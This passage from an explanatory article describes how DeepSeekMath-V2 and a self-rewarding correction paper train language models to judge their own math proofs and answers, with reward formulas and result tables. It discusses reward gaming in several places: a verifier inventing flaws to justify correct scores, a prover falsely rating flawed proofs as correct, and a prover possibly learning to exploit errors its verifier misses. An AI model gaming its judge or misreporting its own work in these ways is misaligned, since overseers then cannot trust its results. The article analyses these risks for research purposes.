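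The verifier can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the flaws it lists. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those scores to train the meta-verifier. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct mark with invented reasons earned little. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also had a model judge its own judgments, but without expert marks to learn from.

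### The reward for admitting a flaw

Next, the researchers trained the prover with the verifier's scores as the reward. They noticed that when they asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they made the accuracy of the self-assessment part of the reward. With $s$ now for the verifier's score, $s'$ for the prover's own score and $m$ for the meta-verifier's score of the self-assessment, the reward is

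$$R = 0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

A response in the wrong format earns nothing.

Suppose the prover has to show that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. It writes, "An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1. The sum is therefore 4*k* + 2, which is divisible by 2." The proof uses the same *k* for both numbers, so it covers only the case in which they are equal. The verifier gives it 0. The prover then earns nothing if it claims that the proof is complete, and 0.24 if it gives itself 0 and explains the flaw well. If it repairs the proof by writing the numbers as 2*j* + 1 and 2*k* + 1, and rates the result correctly, it earns the full reward of 1.

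The table shows the reward for each combination when the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

| Verifier's score | Prover gives itself 0 | Prover gives itself 0.5 | Prover gives itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

When the verifier has found a flaw, the prover always receives a higher reward for admitting it than for hiding it. But the prover gains nothing by writing bad proofs and admitting their flaws, because a proof that the verifier accepts receives at least 0.76 however the prover rates it. The best strategy is to look for flaws and fix as many as possible before finishing.

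DeepSeek used GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average, so how strongly training encourages the prover to admit failure depends on its other attempts at the problem. If all eight attempts fail and the prover admits this in two of them, the average reward is 0.06, and the two admissions become more likely. If instead four attempts succeed, and the prover admits failure in two and falsely claims success in two, the average is 0.56. Both kinds of failed attempt then become less likely, especially the false claims. Training therefore encourages admitting failure most clearly on problems that the prover can hardly ever solve.

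The reward doesn't encourage the prover to express fine degrees of doubt. If the prover assigns a 60% probability to a verifier score of 1 and 40% to a score of 0, it maximizes its expected reward by giving itself a 1. It should report a flaw only when a flaw is more likely than not.

A more serious limit is that a self-assessment counts as accurate if it agrees with the verifier, even when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier overlooks the repeated *k* and gives the proof a score of 1, the prover earns 1.00 for claiming the proof is correct and only 0.76 for pointing out the flaw. With enough training against the same verifier, the prover could learn to write proofs with the errors that the verifier misses, and to rate those proofs as correct.

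### Renewing the verifier

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and mathematicians take longer to mark its proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues gradually automated the marking:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and a majority decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
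4. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

The new labels train the next verifier. Repetition helps because if one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, 16 analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. Confirming a flaw is also easier than finding it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human marking. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures.

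If the verifier always misses a certain type of error, repeating its analysis won't catch it. A proof with such an error gets a score of 1, and the next verifier is trained to treat that proof as correct. The link to human marks was therefore weakest in the final rounds, when the proofs were hardest.

Each round trains the verifier first. The prover starts as a copy of the verifier and then trains on its scores, so the verifier apparently stays fixed while the prover changes. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines the previous round's proving and verifying skills. This arrangement falls between the frozen and changing judges of the earlier experiments, since the verifier changes between rounds and has its own training.

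### What the competition results support

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier. However, the training problems came from a site that collects olympiad problems, and the developers don't mention removing these competitions' problems from the training data.

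The results also required a very large search, so the scores reflect the model, verifier and search combined. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and wrote a new version for every pair. This continued for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. A hard problem could take about 8,000 revised proofs and half a million analyses.

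The competitions provide some independent evidence that the model can judge proofs. Its proofs for all 20 problems that the mathematicians counted as fully solved had passed all 64 checks. On the other four problems, the model typically identified the real flaws in its own work. The sample is small, but the result is encouraging given how poorly GPT-5 judged very hard olympiad proofs.

The final verifier marked the proofs in two other experiments, which favours a model trained to satisfy earlier verifiers. In the first, the prover revised its proofs of 31 problems from the olympiad's 2024 shortlist up to seven times, guided by its own assessments. Average scores rose with the number of revisions, and the proofs it rated highest scored well above its average. In the second, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems. None of these experiments tests training without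 the 0.24 share of the reward for self-assessment, so they can't show whether a prover trained on proof scores alone would have done worse.

DeepSeek seems to have extended self-judgment to its general models. According to the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers during training on tasks that are hard to check, instead of using a separate reward model. Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 says about training platforms* adds that reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its answers. Both accounts are second-hand. The method they describe is closer to K2's self-critique than to DeepSeekMath-V2's separate verifier.

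### Self-assessment used only when answering

*Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating what self-judgment contributes. Despite the paper's title, every training signal comes from known answers. The model uses its own judgment of its answer only when solving a problem, to decide whether to stop or try again.

To build the training examples, the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each problem and eight self-assessments of each solution, and kept one assessment that agreed with the known answer. Where the solution was wrong, they added a successful correction. To make the model harder to mislead, they also told it that some correct solutions were wrong and kept the cases in which it reached the right answer again. After fine-tuning the model on these examples, they trained it further with DPO or PPO, rewarding a correct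 final answer.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 problems from MATH. The last two columns give the share of problems on which the second attempt corrected a wrong answer and the share on which it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Training | First answer | Final answer | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt to self-correct | 65.4% | 51.4% | 1.4% | 15.4% |
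| Fine-tuning on corrections, no verdicts | 71.6% | 70.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuning with verdicts | 72.6% | 77.2% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| The same, then DPO | 72.8% | 78.6% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| The same, then PPO | 75.8% | 80.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| PPO with a single answer | 79.4% | 79.4% | – | – |

The second and third rows are the most useful to compare because both runs used the same number of examples, collected in a similar way. Learning to give a verdict helped the model leave correct answers unchanged, but didn't help it repair more wrong ones.

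The last two rows are less encouraging, because PPO without any self-correction did almost as well. The difference of 0.8 points is four problems. The self-correcting model had a larger lead on two harder sets, scoring 43.4% against 39.5% on OlympiadBench and 38.4% against 33.1% on Minerva Math, but it also writes more text per problem.

PPO beat DPO on all three sets. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues suggest that turning a right-or-wrong reward into preferences may lose information. DPO also had less to learn from, because only 40–60% of the problems produced both a right and a wrong attempt.

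After PPO, the model recognised 98.6% of its right answers on MATH but only 47.6% of its wrong ones. The reward helps to explain this gap. The model gets no reward for accepting a wrong answer, or for rejecting one but failing to repair it. Rejecting a right answer risks losing a reward, so the model does better to accept when in doubt. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, by contrast, gives credit for honestly admitting an error even when the repair fails.

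An experiment with a Llama-3 model measured how much such errors lower accuracy. The model's first answers on MATH were right 37.1% of the time, and self-correction raised this to 40.3%. When the researchers replaced the model's verdicts with checks against the known answers, accuracy reached 46.8%, a gain about three times as large.

Part of the shortfall arose because the model learned to judge from examples of the original Llama-3 model's solutions, while fine-tuning also changed how it solved problems itself. It recognised 86.7% of the original model's wrong answers but only 76.4% of its own new ones. K2's continual updates and DeepSeek's relabelling of new proofs both address this problem by training the judge on the current model's answers.
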